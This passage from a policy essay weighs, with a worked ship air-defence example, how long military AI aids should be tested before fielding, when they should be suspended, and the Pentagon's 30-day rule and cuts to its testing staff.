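Suspending the aid has a much higher bar than investigating it, because a weakened aid can still be better than none. Suppose officers catch 85% of hostile aircraft unaided. With the aid, they act on 96% of its correct warnings and find 20% of the aircraft it misses. They then catch more with the aid than without it until its sensitivity falls below about 86%, so suspending it at 90% would increase the number of misses. The 85% figure may be optimistic if officers have not practised working unaided.

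There is little general agreement on such levels. Richard and colleagues say it is an open research question how much an agent's behaviour must change before its users should retest it, return to an earlier version or withdraw it. The ship's levels come from invented figures, so another user would have to work out different ones.

The captain should be able to suspend the aid immediately, but someone outside both the crew and the supplier should decide when to restore it. That person will need records of what went wrong. CSET recommends that units document system flaws and user mistakes, and recertify regularly.

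### Thirty days to field a new model

All this takes time, and the Pentagon wants new models quickly. Its 30-day rule comes from the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers in a way that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Read literally, the rule requires the department to be able to field a model within 30 days, but doesn't require every unit to use every new model.

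The White House's later *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) calls for "rapid onboarding" of advanced models. It does not mandate deployment within a month, although Kane and Chaudhry write that it does. It requires testing and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods for review.

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfect systems. His strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. When he announced changes to weapons buying in November 2025, he said he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).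 He has a point, since soldiers have to fight with inferior equipment while they wait for a better system.

Integration can take less than thirty days. An unnamed official said the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The ship meets about 13 hostile aircraft in four days. Catching all 13 would show only that a new model's sensitivity was at least 79%, so a four-day test has to rely on stored cases.

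Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers to adopting AI had to go, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026, it raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or equipment. They also think haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it when nobody has determined where it fails.

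A partial reply published by the Council on Foreign Relations argues that some warnings about military AI are overblown because they rest on tests of unmodified commercial models, under conditions unlike those of responsible use. That is a fair criticism of those tests, but the remedy is more realistic testing, which also takes time and staff.

In the ship example, whether to test a new version before fielding it depends on how long the test takes. Suppose the present aid catches 95 hostile aircraft a month, and the new version is equally likely to catch 98 or 85. If the navy fields the new version at once and it is the worse one, monitoring would probably reveal this after about 44 hostile tracks, by which time there would have been four or five extra misses. If the navy tests first and the new version is the better one, each month of testing means three extra misses. A one-month test is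 therefore worth doing, but a three-month test, with nine extra misses, is worse than fielding the new version immediately and monitoring it closely.

That result supports something close to Hegseth's 30 days, provided the navy uses them for testing and quickly finds out what each aircraft was. If the crew seldom finds out, a bad version could stay in use for months. The calculation also leaves out rare disasters. A version that might lead the crew to shoot down an airliner needs a longer test, because monitoring would reveal the problem only after people had died.

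The Pentagon can test a model properly in a month only if test cases, equipment and staff are ready before it arrives. CSIS found that only about 2% of benchmarking studies of language models concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biological threats. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, though the number had risen back to 45 by September. Military Times reports that the office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 a year earlier. As of February 2026, it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track projects for new weapons.

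Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them, and GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. Outsiders will now find it harder to check, because the office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said it removed them because adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from them.
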